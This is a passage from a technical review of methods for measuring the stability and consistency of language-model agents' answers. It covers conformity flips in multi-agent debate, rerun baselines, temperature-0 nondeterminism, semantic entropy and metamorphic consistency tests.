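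Agreement was still informative, since the error rate on disputed questions was 63.1%. However, calculating the error rate for either agreed or disputed questions required the answer key. The agents were also copies of one model running at temperature zero, so five identical answers were closer to one opinion repeated than to five independent opinions.

### The same 960 flips under three counting rules

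Even with labels, a study that uses only two categories can misjudge whether flips did harm. One example is the 960 cases of strict conformity, in which an agent kept its answer when alone but switched to a peer's answer when it saw one.

In the June 2026 version of their paper, Hao and colleagues defined a harmful flip as a change from a correct answer to a wrong one, and a beneficial flip as the reverse. They reported that 63.6% of the 960 flips were harmful and 36.4% beneficial. Those figures add up to 100%, which would mean that no flips were between two wrong answers. The current version lists 295 flips from correct to wrong, 349 from wrong to correct and 316 from one wrong answer to another. The 63.6% combines the first and third groups, so the earlier version counted every flip that ended at a wrong answer as correct to wrong.

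A careful reader could have caught this mistake in the June version, because its section on prediction counted 295 harmful cases while its main result implied 611. The accuracy equation shows the same mistake in its figures for reflection. The June version classed 1,196 of the 1,923 reflection flips (62.2%) as going from correct to wrong, and the other 727 as corrections. Accuracy would then have dropped by 9 points, but the same version reported a rise from 36.9% to 42.2%. Its results for GPQA-Diamond probably have the same problem, since 40 beneficial and 53 harmful flips account for all 93 adoptions there.

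Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, uses the opposite rule. Hu calls a revision harmful if the first answer was correct and beneficial if the first answer was wrong, so a flip from one wrong answer to another counts as beneficial. The table shows how each rule classifies the 960 flips.

| Rule | Harmful | Beneficial | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful unless the new answer is correct (June version) | 611 (63.6%) | 349 (36.4%) | – |
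| Harmful only if the old answer was correct (Hu) | 295 (30.7%) | 665 (69.3%) | – |
| Three separate types (current version) | 295 (30.7%) | 349 (36.4%) | 316 (32.9%) |

Nearly two-thirds of the flips count as harmful under one two-way rule, while more than two-thirds count as beneficial under the other. When the flips are sorted into three types, corrections slightly outnumber new errors, for a net gain of 54 correct answers. By this count harmful influence does not dominate, although the June version had offered an explanation of why it does.

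A flip from one wrong answer to another can still be an improvement. *Beyond Correctness* used puzzles whose answers are colored grids, so it could measure how far each wrong answer was from the right one. When models revised wrong answers in response to their peers, the new answers tended to be closer to the solution, even if they were still wrong. Multiple-choice letters have no such distance, so researchers can at most report flips between wrong answers separately.

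Without labels, the 960 cases can no longer be separated into the three types. If the control is also missing, those 960 cases can't be identified either, and the only count available is the 2,141 times an agent adopted a peer's answer for any reason.

### An agent can only adopt a correct answer that somebody gave

The three-way count still doesn't measure how well agents choose between right and wrong peers, because some agents have no correct peer to follow. On a disputed question, an agent with the correct answer always has at least one peer with a wrong answer, but an agent with a wrong answer may have only wrong peers. This was the case for 49.2% of the 1,811 agent-question pairs in which the agent started with a wrong answer and kept it under reflection.

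About 920 of those pairs had at least one correct peer, and in 349 of them, or 38%, the agent switched to the correct answer. Of the 1,466 pairs that started correct and did not change under reflection, 295, or 20%, switched to a wrong answer. When they had the opportunity, agents therefore moved toward the correct answer at almost twice the rate they moved away from it, even though the raw counts are similar.

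This doesn't prove that the agents recognized good answers. An agent with at least one correct peer may have had three or four, and may have followed the majority. Questions that at least one agent answered correctly are also likely to be easier than the rest.

*Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) compares an agent's tendency to correct wrong answers with its tendency to overturn correct ones. This measure improved in all six comparisons when agents gave one another targeted advice instead of just sharing answers. Calculating it requires correct-answer labels. Without them, a researcher can count how many peers gave a different answer but not how many gave the right one. A group that rarely corrects itself may have poor judgment, or it may never have produced a correct answer to copy.

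### Predicting who will follow is easier than predicting who should

Hao and colleagues also directly tested how much a system can achieve without labels or a control. They tried to predict from the first round alone which agents would adopt a peer's answer. Their nine inputs included the probability the model assigned to its own answer, the length of its reasoning, the number of peers who agreed with it and the size of the largest group that disagreed.

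The predictions had an AUC of 0.804 for adoption in general, but only 0.661 for harmful adoption, in which an agent gave up a correct answer for a peer's wrong one. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen adopter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-adopter, where 0.5 is guessing. Harmful adoption is also much rarer, with 501 cases in 5,200, compared with 2,141 for adoption of any kind.

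The gap makes sense because an agent whose four peers all disagree with it is likely to give in whether it is right or wrong. The inputs describe the pressure on the agent well but contain little information about which side is correct.

For the fifth of cases with the highest predicted risk of adoption, Hao and colleagues then instructed agents to re-evaluate the question independently and change their answer only if they could identify a concrete reason it was wrong. According to the June version, adoption in this group fell by 9.0 points, compared with 3.7 points when a randomly chosen fifth got the same instruction. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points in the targeted group and by 0.15 points across all 5,200 cases, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.73 to +0.40.

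Only 19.4% of the agents in the targeted group started with the correct answer, so the instruction to resist peers could preserve few correct answers and many wrong ones. It prevented 2.1 points' worth of corrections. The June version counts the other 6.9 points of prevented adoption as negative, but these include changes from one wrong answer to another. If the instruction affected only adoption, the accuracy equation implies that it saved only about 1.4 points' worth of correct answers, and that the remaining 5.6 points were changes between wrong answers. These estimates are noisy, but they show how a system can resist its peers much more often without becoming more accurate.

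With labels and the control, the same approach appeared to work very well. Hao and colleagues limited the experiment to the 1,466 cases in which the agent started with the correct answer and kept it under reflection. They gave the instruction in the 294 cases at highest risk, and accuracy on them rose from 42.5% to 57.1%.

This accuracy gain shows only that the agents changed their answers less often. Every agent in the group began with the correct answer, so any change was a mistake, and accuracy was 100% minus the flip rate. When flips fell from 57.5% to 42.9%, accuracy had to rise by the same amount. Any instruction that made the agents less likely to change their answers would have raised accuracy too. In practice, selecting such a group requires the answer key, which makes the debate unnecessary.

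Hu argues that this obstacle applies to any filter that tries to block harmful revisions after the fact. A revision is harmful exactly when the first answer was correct, so recognizing harmful revisions requires identifying correct first answers. The filter's performance therefore can't exceed the model's ability to judge its own correctness from the same signals. Across six model families, the best signals available without labels, such as stated confidence, word probabilities and internal activations, identified correct first answers with an AUC between 0.64 and 0.89. A filter based on confidence had to block most beneficial revisions to catch about 95% of harmful ones.

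Hu's two-way definition makes this trade-off look somewhat worse than it is, because some of the blocked "beneficial" revisions may have led to another wrong answer, and blocking those doesn't lower accuracy. But more access to the model didn't remove the problem. Altering the internal activations associated with correctness changed how often the models revised their answers, but harmful and beneficial revisions rose and fell together. A classifier given the models' written reasons for changing their answers did no better than chance. Hu suggests adding information before the agent revises, such as retrieved evidence or an external check, which would partly replace the missing labels.

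## Running the same question repeatedly to measure baseline variation

A flip in an agent's answer means little unless researchers know how often the answer flips when nothing relevant has changed. They can measure this baseline variation by asking the same question several times, without an answer key or a reflection step.

### The procedure

1. Fix the exact prompt, model version, temperature, tools and limit on response length, and record them.
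2. Ask each question k times, each time in a fresh conversation. If the agent uses tools, restore its files and accounts to the same starting state before every run.
3. Extract the final answer from each response, and convert answers that differ only in form, such as "0.5" and "1/2", to a single form.
4. Compute a stability score for each question.
5. Average the scores over all questions, and calculate an interval by resampling whole questions.

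Suppose five runs give A, A, A, B, C. The table shows three common scores for step 4, with their values if the five answers were all identical or all different.

| Score | Calculation | A, A, A, B, C | All identical | All different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common answer | 3 of 5 runs | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Pairwise disagreement | 7 of 10 pairs differ | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Entropy | −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) | 0.95 nats | 0 | 1.61 nats |

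Entropy measures how unpredictable the answer is, in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. The share of the most common answer does not depend on how the remaining runs are divided. If the fifth run had given B instead of C, that share would still be 0.6, but disagreement would fall to 0.6 and entropy to 0.67.

Pairwise disagreement is the best default because its expected value doesn't depend on k, so a study with three runs per question is comparable to one with ten. The other two scores tend to make an agent look more stable when there are few runs. It is easy to pair each run with itself by mistake, which would lower the disagreement in this example from 0.7 to 0.56.

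### How many runs and how many questions

Five runs of a single question will usually reveal severe instability but often miss mild instability. If an agent is equally likely to give either of two answers, all five runs will agree only 6% of the time. If it gives one answer 90% of the time, all five will agree 59% of the time, and the question will look stable. At 95% confidence, five identical answers show only that the agent gives that answer at least about 55% of the time. Showing that it does so at least 95% of the time would take 59 identical answers.

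Some researchers therefore use many more runs. Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, put each of 41 data science questions to GPT-4o 100 times. On the hard supervised-learning questions, its scores were split almost evenly between full success and failure, so a single run could easily have given either result. They tested only OpenAI models, between March and June 2025, and do not claim that newer models are equally unstable. Even with 100 runs, the estimated frequency of an answer that appears half the time has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way.

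An average over many questions needs far fewer runs per question. Suppose that a third of the questions are toss-ups between two answers and the rest always get the same answer, so that the true average disagreement is 16.7%. With a budget of about 500 calls, a researcher could divide them in several ways:

| Questions | Runs per question | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 5.0 points |
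| 100 | 5 | 2.5 points |
| 250 | 2 | 2.4 points |

More runs make each question's score more precise, but they don't reduce the uncertainty from sampling only 22 questions. Five runs on 100 questions give almost the same precision as two runs on 250, and also provide some information about individual questions.

Step 5 resamples whole questions for the same reason. Five runs on 100 questions give 1,000 pairs, but pairs from the same question largely repeat the same information. In this example, treating them as independent would give a standard error of 1.2 points, less than half the real one. The step instead draws 100 questions at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, keeps all five runs of each, and recomputes the average. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages forms the interval.

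### Extracting the answer can create or hide instability

Comparing answers to multiple-choice questions is usually easy. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes it as trivial because each answer is one letter. However, a model may respond with "C", "(C)" or the full text of option C, and a program that compares responses character by character will count these as three different answers.

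Extraction can also make an agent look more stable than it is. If the software assigns a default answer to every response it can't read, those responses will all agree. It is safer to count unreadable responses separately and report how many there were. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, reports catching a less obvious fault, in which the extraction software removed the indentation at the start of programs. This can break a working Python program, because indentation is part of Python's syntax.

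Comparing only scores or counts across repeated runs can miss differences between the answers. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5 three times on the same task, writing test cases for 43 software requirements. The success rate was close to 96% each time. For 33 of the requirements, every run produced the same number of valid test cases, but the cases themselves could differ.

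Comparing entire responses has the opposite problem. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), almost every run of GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 0.7 produced a new text, but many of those texts may have given the same answer.

### Grouping free-text answers by meaning

The standard approach for free text is semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues tested it on six models in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). They sampled ten answers to each question and grouped two answers together if each entailed the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. For a question about France's capital, "Paris" and "It's Paris" would go in one group. The researchers then applied the entropy formula to the groups. In the simplest version, each group's share is the fraction of answers in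 it, so five answers split into groups of three, one and one would again give 0.95 nats.

Two long responses to the same question may present different facts without contradicting each other. One biography might begin with the person's family and another with their profession. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split GPT-4's biographies into individual claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and had the model answer each question three more times. They then calculated entropy for each question, so that differences in the order of facts would not count as disagreement.

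The grouping can separate answers that most readers would consider the same. When asked when a television service was launched, one model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year, but the year does not entail the full date, so the method treated the model as uncertain. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) tested this on 1,000 questions by pairing the shortest correct answer with the longest, such as "Charles Darwin" with a full sentence that also gave the year of publication. Although both answers in each pair stated the same fact, the average entailment score was only 0.291 out of 1.

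Grouping answers by entailment can also merge answers that differ. *Anchor and Check* (2026) checked 200 pairs that a small entailment model had merged and found that 8% were clearly wrong. For short factual answers, exact matching after cleaning up the format may be good enough. On two sets of trivia-style questions, switching from exact matching to entailment made agreement-based scores slightly worse at identifying errors, though a stronger entailment model might have helped. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that grouping also assumes that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. A chain of close paraphrases can violate this assumption.

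Another criticism concerns sample size. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, show that semantic entropy from ten answers is usually too low because some meanings never appear in the sample. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species they have not yet seen, and one of their formulas uses the number of categories that appeared exactly once:

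estimated number of categories = categories seen × runs / (runs − categories seen once)

For A, A, A, B, C, the formula gives 3 × 5 / (5 − 2) = 5 possible answers, two of them not yet seen. A matching correction raises the entropy from 0.95 to 1.49 nats. The corrected value is plausible for an open question but impossible for a multiple-choice question with four options, where entropy can't exceed 1.39. McCabe and colleagues combined the formula with a second estimate based on entailment scores. In all 20 combinations of model and dataset they tested, their version came closer than the standard one to a reference value calculated from 100 answers.

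Finally, a low score may be a product of training. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) collected ten answers per question and found that all ten had the same meaning on 1.0% of questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the version trained to follow instructions. The model may simply have learned to give more uniform answers. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports that between 39% and 99% of the questions that produced false answers had a semantic entropy of zero, depending on the dataset.

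### Why runs differ even at temperature 0

Identical requests often produce different text even at temperature 0, where a model always chooses the most probable token (a word or part of a word) and so should produce the same text each time. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* found distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for GPT-4o-mini and 9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

The differences begin with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. In a language model, the effects are usually tiny, but they can change which of two closely matched tokens is more likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, and "have"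 led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. Once two runs choose different words, the model generates the rest of each answer from different text. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these variations are significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but negligible near 0 or 1.

Yuan and colleagues attributed the changing order of addition to the scheduling of parallel calculations. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that the order usually changes because the server processes a different number of requests together, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. The article argues that scheduling isn't the main cause, because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same chip gives exactly the same result.

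To demonstrate this, Thinking Machines sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct responses. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After the engineers made the order of addition independent of the number of requests, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test, this change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

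The original variation was mostly in wording, and even the two birthplaces are compatible because Queens is part of New York City. But on long reasoning problems, rounding can change the final answer. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and number of simultaneous requests. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations. On a set of 500 math problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point. More precise arithmetic eliminated the variation on AIME.

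Temperature 0 is therefore a poor setting for measuring baseline variation. On a public service, it mixes the model's own uncertainty with the effects of server load. On a private server with a constant load, every run may be identical even if the model assigns two answers almost equal probability. Verma encountered this when a model returned the same program on every retry at temperature 0. If the temperature can be set, it is better to use the one at which people will use the agent. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* notes that GPT-5 doesn't let users set it.

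### Changes over days and model updates

Runs made within the same hour can't show whether the agent will answer the same way next week. The provider may update the model, its hidden instructions or the software that runs it, sometimes without changing the model's name. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June.

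Cummins-Mburu and colleagues ran about 100 short tests on 16 models on a regular schedule in the second half of August 2026, most of them daily. Scores changed enough from day to day to alter the rankings. GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 on August 17 but scored lower on August 23 and 26. But each model had only one attempt at each test per day, so the results don't show whether a model's performance changed between days or its scores just varied between runs. The two models' averages were 73% and 72%, close enough that chance could reverse their order.

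To separate variation between runs from changes over time, a researcher can run each question several times a day on several days, then compare pairs of runs from the same day with pairs from different days. If 20% of same-day pairs disagree and 30% of different-day pairs do, something that changed between days accounts for the extra 10 points. Measuring the baseline one week and running a debate experiment the next is risky for the same reason. Alternating baseline and debate runs within the same period exposes both to the same updates.

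### A statistical test of consistency

In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) define the repeated-run score more formally. They choose a measure that rates the similarity of two outputs from 0 to 1, such as exact matching, a comparison of meaning or another model's judgment. The score for a question is the average similarity over all pairs of its outputs, a type of average called a U-statistic. With exact matching, the score equals 1 minus pairwise disagreement, so the outputs A, A, A, B, C score 0.3.

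This score is an unbiased estimate of θ (theta), the similarity to expect between two new outputs for the same question. Raj and colleagues average the scores over M questions to get Ū, and use the standard deviation of the scores, σ, to test whether the agent is perfectly consistent:

T = √M × (Ū − 1) / σ

At the usual 5% level, the test rejects perfect consistency if T is below −1.645. If 100 questions have an average score of 0.83 and a standard deviation of 0.25, T is −6.8, which is strong evidence of inconsistency.

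The test works badly when an agent is perfectly or almost perfectly consistent, which is the case it is meant to test. No pair can score above 1, so a perfectly consistent agent scores exactly 1 on every question. σ is then zero, so T is zero divided by zero and doesn't follow the normal distribution that Raj and colleagues derive for this case. The test can also miss inconsistency. If an agent gives five identical answers to each of 99 questions but splits four to one on the last, T is −1.0 and the test doesn't reject perfect consistency, even though a single pair of different answers disproves it. With graded similarity measures, the test can instead reject a consistent agent because harmless rephrasing lowers its score below 1.

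An interval for θ is more useful. In the first example, Raj and colleagues' formula for moderate samples gives an interval of about 0.78 to 0.88. A researcher could also replace the 1 in the test with a tolerance, such as 0.95, and check whether the agent falls short of it.

The theory also assumes that all questions share the same θ, which is rarely realistic. In the re-asking experiment with GPT-4o, all three runs agreed on 136 questions, while nine questions got three different answers. If questions differ, the average is still meaningful, and the interval is still valid as long as the questions tested are a random sample of the questions of interest. The assumption matters more when planning a study. Raj and colleagues suggest roughly equal numbers of questions and runs as a default, as in the 22-by-22 design above, but that design is the least precise of the three when stability varies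 between questions. They acknowledge that the best division then depends on how much stability varies.

In their experiments, Raj and colleagues compared the agents' sequences of actions and their outputs, but they scored each output only as a pass or a fail. Pass/fail scoring requires an answer key and counts two different wrong answers as agreement. The consistency formula from Rabanser and colleagues has the same two problems. Researchers without an answer key can use the same U-statistic to compare the answers directly.

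### When reruns can replace a self-reflection control

GPT-4o's answers changed less under reflection (8.8% or 16.7%, depending on the instruction) than between reruns (22.4%), probably because an agent that is shown its old answer tends to stay close to it.

Verma measured this anchoring by giving 378 programming tasks to three small versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. When a program failed its tests, the model got up to eight more attempts. Depending on the condition, it saw only the original task again (blind resampling), its failed program with a notice that it was wrong, the program with the test results, or all of this plus an instruction to diagnose the failure first (reflection). The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by the end.

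| Model size | Blind resampling | Failed program and notice | With test results | With reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3 billion | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7 billion | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

The two smaller models did best when they never saw their failed program. At 7 billion parameters, the difference between reflection and blind resampling was not statistically significant, but reflection used 2.5 times as many output tokens. When the models saw their previous program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% under blind resampling. Reflection reduced this copying by about a third. In a separate experiment, lengthening the prompt with solutions to other tasks had no measurable effect, so prompt length alone probably doesn't explain the harm from seeing the failed program.

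For the smallest model, the choice of control reversed the conclusion. The version with test results scored 12.2 percentage points higher than the model's first attempt, which solved 56.6% of tasks, but 6.1 points lower than blind resampling.

These results don't show that reruns generally produce better answers. A task counted as solved if any attempt passed, which favors varied attempts, and the system used the tests to decide when to stop. Without an answer key, nobody would know which of nine different programs to keep. The models also saw only failed programs and knew they had failed, whereas an agent in an ordinary reflection control may be reviewing a correct answer. But the copying rates do show that reruns and reflection measure different kinds of variation.

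Reruns are a suitable baseline if the agent also can't see its earlier answer in the condition being compared, as when a researcher rewords a question or shows an agent only its peers' answers. If a debate also shows the agent its own earlier answer, the rerun rate will often be too high, and subtracting it will understate the peers' effect. But being told to reconsider can also unsettle an answer that reruns would leave unchanged, so the error can go in either direction. A study that has only reruns should therefore report the rerun rate next to the debate's flip rate, and not present the difference as the effect of debate.

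## Changing the question in ways that should not change the answer

Changing the question can sometimes reveal an error that the agent repeats whenever the original question is rerun. A researcher picks a change with a predictable effect on the correct answer, gives the agent both versions of the question in separate conversations, and counts how often the two answers don't relate as expected. Software testers use the same method, called metamorphic testing, on programs whose correct output is hard to calculate.

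Invariance tests change a question in ways that should not change its answer. Other tests use two logically related questions, where the answer to one restricts the answer to the other.

| Change | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase the question | Same answer |
| Reorder the options | Same option, whatever its new letter |
| Add an irrelevant detail | Same answer |
| Negate the claim | The two probabilities add up to 100% |
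| Ask about something the event implies | At least as probable as the event itself |
| Ask about a sprint record at a later date | The record can't get slower |

### What a violation proves

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that an event will happen and, in another conversation, a 60% chance that it won't. The two answers should add up to 100%, but they add up to 110%. If the right forecast for the event is 50%, the second answer is 10 points too high, and if it is 40%, the first is 10 points too high. If it is 90%, the answers are off by 40 and 50 points. The two errors always total at least 10 points, so at least one answer is off by 5 points or more, but we can't tell which from the two numbers alone.

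Passing these tests proves much less than failing them. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase tests on every question. As with disagreement between reruns, violations only set a minimum on the error, so a forecaster with no violations could still have an error of any size.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this reasoning to tasks where people can't easily judge the answers, including chess. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board can't change who is winning. They tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human, on 200,000 such positions. Its evaluation, on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), moved by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. A targeted search for failures found up to nine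 times as many large ones as random sampling did, so a model may make serious errors even if its violation rate on random questions is low.

They also asked GPT-3.5 to make bail decisions about 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, the model refused bail but approved it for a version of the same suspect with a worse criminal record.

Their forecasting experiment covered four relations. The table shows the share of tests with a violation above 0.2, on scales from 0 to 1.

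| Relation | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Order over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Bayes' rule requires that P(A) × P(B given A) equal P(B) × P(A given B). GPT-4 barely improved on this check, which Fluri and colleagues take as a sign that complex checks will keep finding failures as models get better. But the checks are scored on different scales, which probably explains some of the high violation rate. The Bayes score is a square root, so a gap of just over 0.04 between the two products counts as a violation above 0.2.

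A violation can also come from a simple mistake in reading the question or reporting the answer. In many of GPT-3.5's worst negation failures, the model overlooked the word "not", or reasoned correctly and then reported the probability of the opposite event.

### Consistency and forecast accuracy

Paleka and colleagues extended the approach to ten relations and put them all on one scale. They treat the forecaster as a bookmaker and calculate the profit that a bettor could guarantee however events turn out. If a is the forecast for an event and b the forecast for its negation, the guaranteed profit is

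V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

The 50% and 60% pair scores about 0.01, which is the paper's threshold for failing. Forecasts of 89% and 1% are also off by 10 points, since they add up to 90% instead of 100%, but they score 0.057 because an error counts for more near certainty. At this threshold, o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of negation tests and 56% of paraphrase tests on questions from prediction markets.

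To test whether consistency predicts accuracy, they used past questions with known outcomes. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, and compared it with consistency across various models and prompts.

| Measure | Correlation with Brier score, market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability: P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
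| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten relations | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The ten relations together did only slightly better than an exam unrelated to forecasting. A second consistency score, based on a statistical test, did better, at 0.85 and 0.66. But much of the link may be because stronger models are better at both.

When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts on related questions to make them more consistent, violations of the targeted relations fell, but neither accuracy nor consistency on other relations reliably improved. Training for accuracy as a way to improve consistency looks somewhat more promising. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the outcomes of forecasting questions, without targeting consistency. On the same set of tests, the guaranteed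 profits available from inconsistent forecasts fell by 15% overall and by 75% for questions joined by "and", although consistency between questions and their negations got worse.

### Newer tests of probabilities

Testing two or three questions at a time can miss contradictions that appear only in a larger set. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) therefore calculates the profit a bettor could guarantee against a whole set of stock-return forecasts. Coherence varied considerably among recent models, and GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent as the forecasts covered more days and assets.

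The measured violation also depends on how the probability is read from the model. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares two methods on the same Qwen model. The average negation violation was 0.293 when the probability came from the model's first token and 0.122 when the model stated it as a number.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven current models on a relation that requires more inference. In one example, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. Judging by the track records, there is a 25.8% chance that one of them, a newspaper, is careful. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless. The overall chance must then be

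0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

A model contradicts itself if it gives these component figures but answers 40% when asked directly. Potash measured the gap between the direct answer and the calculated one in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. The average gap ranged from 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 0.12. Longer reasoning was not associated with smaller gaps.

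All the questions had exact answers, so Potash could check whether larger gaps came with larger errors. Within each model, they did for the direct answer, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this correlation is guaranteed by arithmetic, since two numbers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. When the gap was large, Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct answer was usually further from the truth than its calculated one, while the reverse was true for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. A researcher without labels therefore can't resolve a contradiction by always trusting the direct answer or always trusting the calculated one.

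### Checking that a rewording means the same thing

An invariance test depends on paraphrases that keep the question's meaning. One of Fluri and colleagues' questions was whether armed conflict between the United States and China would cause at least 100 deaths before 2050. A GPT-4 paraphrase that passed a manual check replaced "deaths" with "casualties", which usually include the wounded, so a forecaster could sensibly give that version a higher probability.

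Automatic checks catch some of these mistakes. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) rejected any paraphrase of a math problem that changed a number or no longer implied the original, and used a language model to confirm that the meaning was unchanged. But the model that checks the paraphrases can miss the same changes in meaning as the model that wrote them.

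*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) reworded the same material in two ways. Four models read single conditions from rules such as the EU AI Act and labeled each one as checkable by a fixed procedure ("logs are retained for twenty-four months") or as needing judgment ("the disclosure is adequate"). Rhodes called a condition contested if the models disagreed on its label, and used conditions with unanimous labels as controls. For the first rewording, Claude Haiku wrote paraphrases and checked that they were equivalent. For the second, fixed templates put neutral wording around the condition, with no model involved. The table shows how often each model contradicted its own label.

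| Model | Paraphrases: contested | Paraphrases: control | Templates: contested | Templates: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 28% | 6% | 33% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 8% | 44% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 25% | 8% | 13% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16% | 10% | 20% | 27% |

GPT-4o appears to be the steadiest of the four models on contested conditions when tested only with paraphrases, but it is the least steady with templates. Rhodes attributes this to GPT-4o labeling nearly every contested condition as needing judgment, which hid its instability until the templates disrupted that tendency. Sonnet, by contrast, shows a clear effect under paraphrases and almost none under templates.

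The controls show that rewording changes some labels more than others. They can't fully rule out a change of meaning, because a slight shift in meaning could change the label of a borderline case but not a clear one. The templates are better evidence on this point, since they keep the condition's wording unchanged, and Opus's 33% against 5% is hard to attribute to a bad paraphrase. However, templates cover only a narrow range of wordings. A study that can run both paraphrases and templates should report both results without averaging them.

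### Subtracting baseline variation

A rewording test needs a measure of baseline variation that uses the same number of calls. Fluri and colleagues scored each question by the largest gap between answers to four phrasings. For comparison, they asked GPT-3.5 the same phrasing four times. About 6% of questions had a gap above 0.2, compared with about 30% across different phrasings, so chance explains at most about a fifth of the gaps above 0.2 in the rewording test.

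When Rhodes reran the original wording months later, only 1.0% of Opus's labels and 2.8% of GPT-4o's changed. These figures are not directly comparable with the flip rates, because they come from a single rerun of clear and contested conditions together. The flip rates count a contradiction anywhere among several variants, which becomes more likely with every added call. The closest baseline would repeat each contested condition as many times as there are rewordings of it.

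If the answers are categories, a researcher can run each wording several times and calculate

wording effect = disagreement between wordings − average disagreement within a wording

Suppose an agent answers C in 80% of runs and B in the rest under the original wording, but gives each answer half the time under the new one. Two runs with different wordings disagree 50% of the time. Two runs with the same wording disagree 32% of the time under the original and 50% under the new one, which averages 41%. The effect of the rewording is the difference, 9 points. Subtracting only the original's 32% would give 18 points, because it would also count the extra randomness under the new wording. With two possible answers, the effect equals the square of the change in how often the agent gives each one (0.3² = 0.09). Even a large change therefore produces a small effect, so it helps to report the change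 as well.

The risk experiment by Mikaelson and colleagues, which estimated the sure payment that a model values as much as a gamble, is a good test of this kind of correction. They report a standard deviation for repeats (0.31 tokens for Claude Opus 5) and the largest difference between any two versions of the prompt, leaving out the most extreme fifth when there were dozens of versions. These figures aren't directly comparable, since the largest difference grows with the number of versions. If each version's estimate varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.31, and the errors are roughly normal, one can calculate the largest difference to expect when the version has no effect.

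| What changed | Versions | Difference for Opus 5 (tokens) | Expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten prompt | 37 | 0.86 | about 0.8 |
| Added sentence | 31 | 0.91 | about 0.8 |
| Response format | 3 | 0.43 | about 0.5 |
| Order of the two options | 2 | 0.95 | about 0.35 |
| Payments shown together or separately | 2 | 1.46 | about 0.35 |

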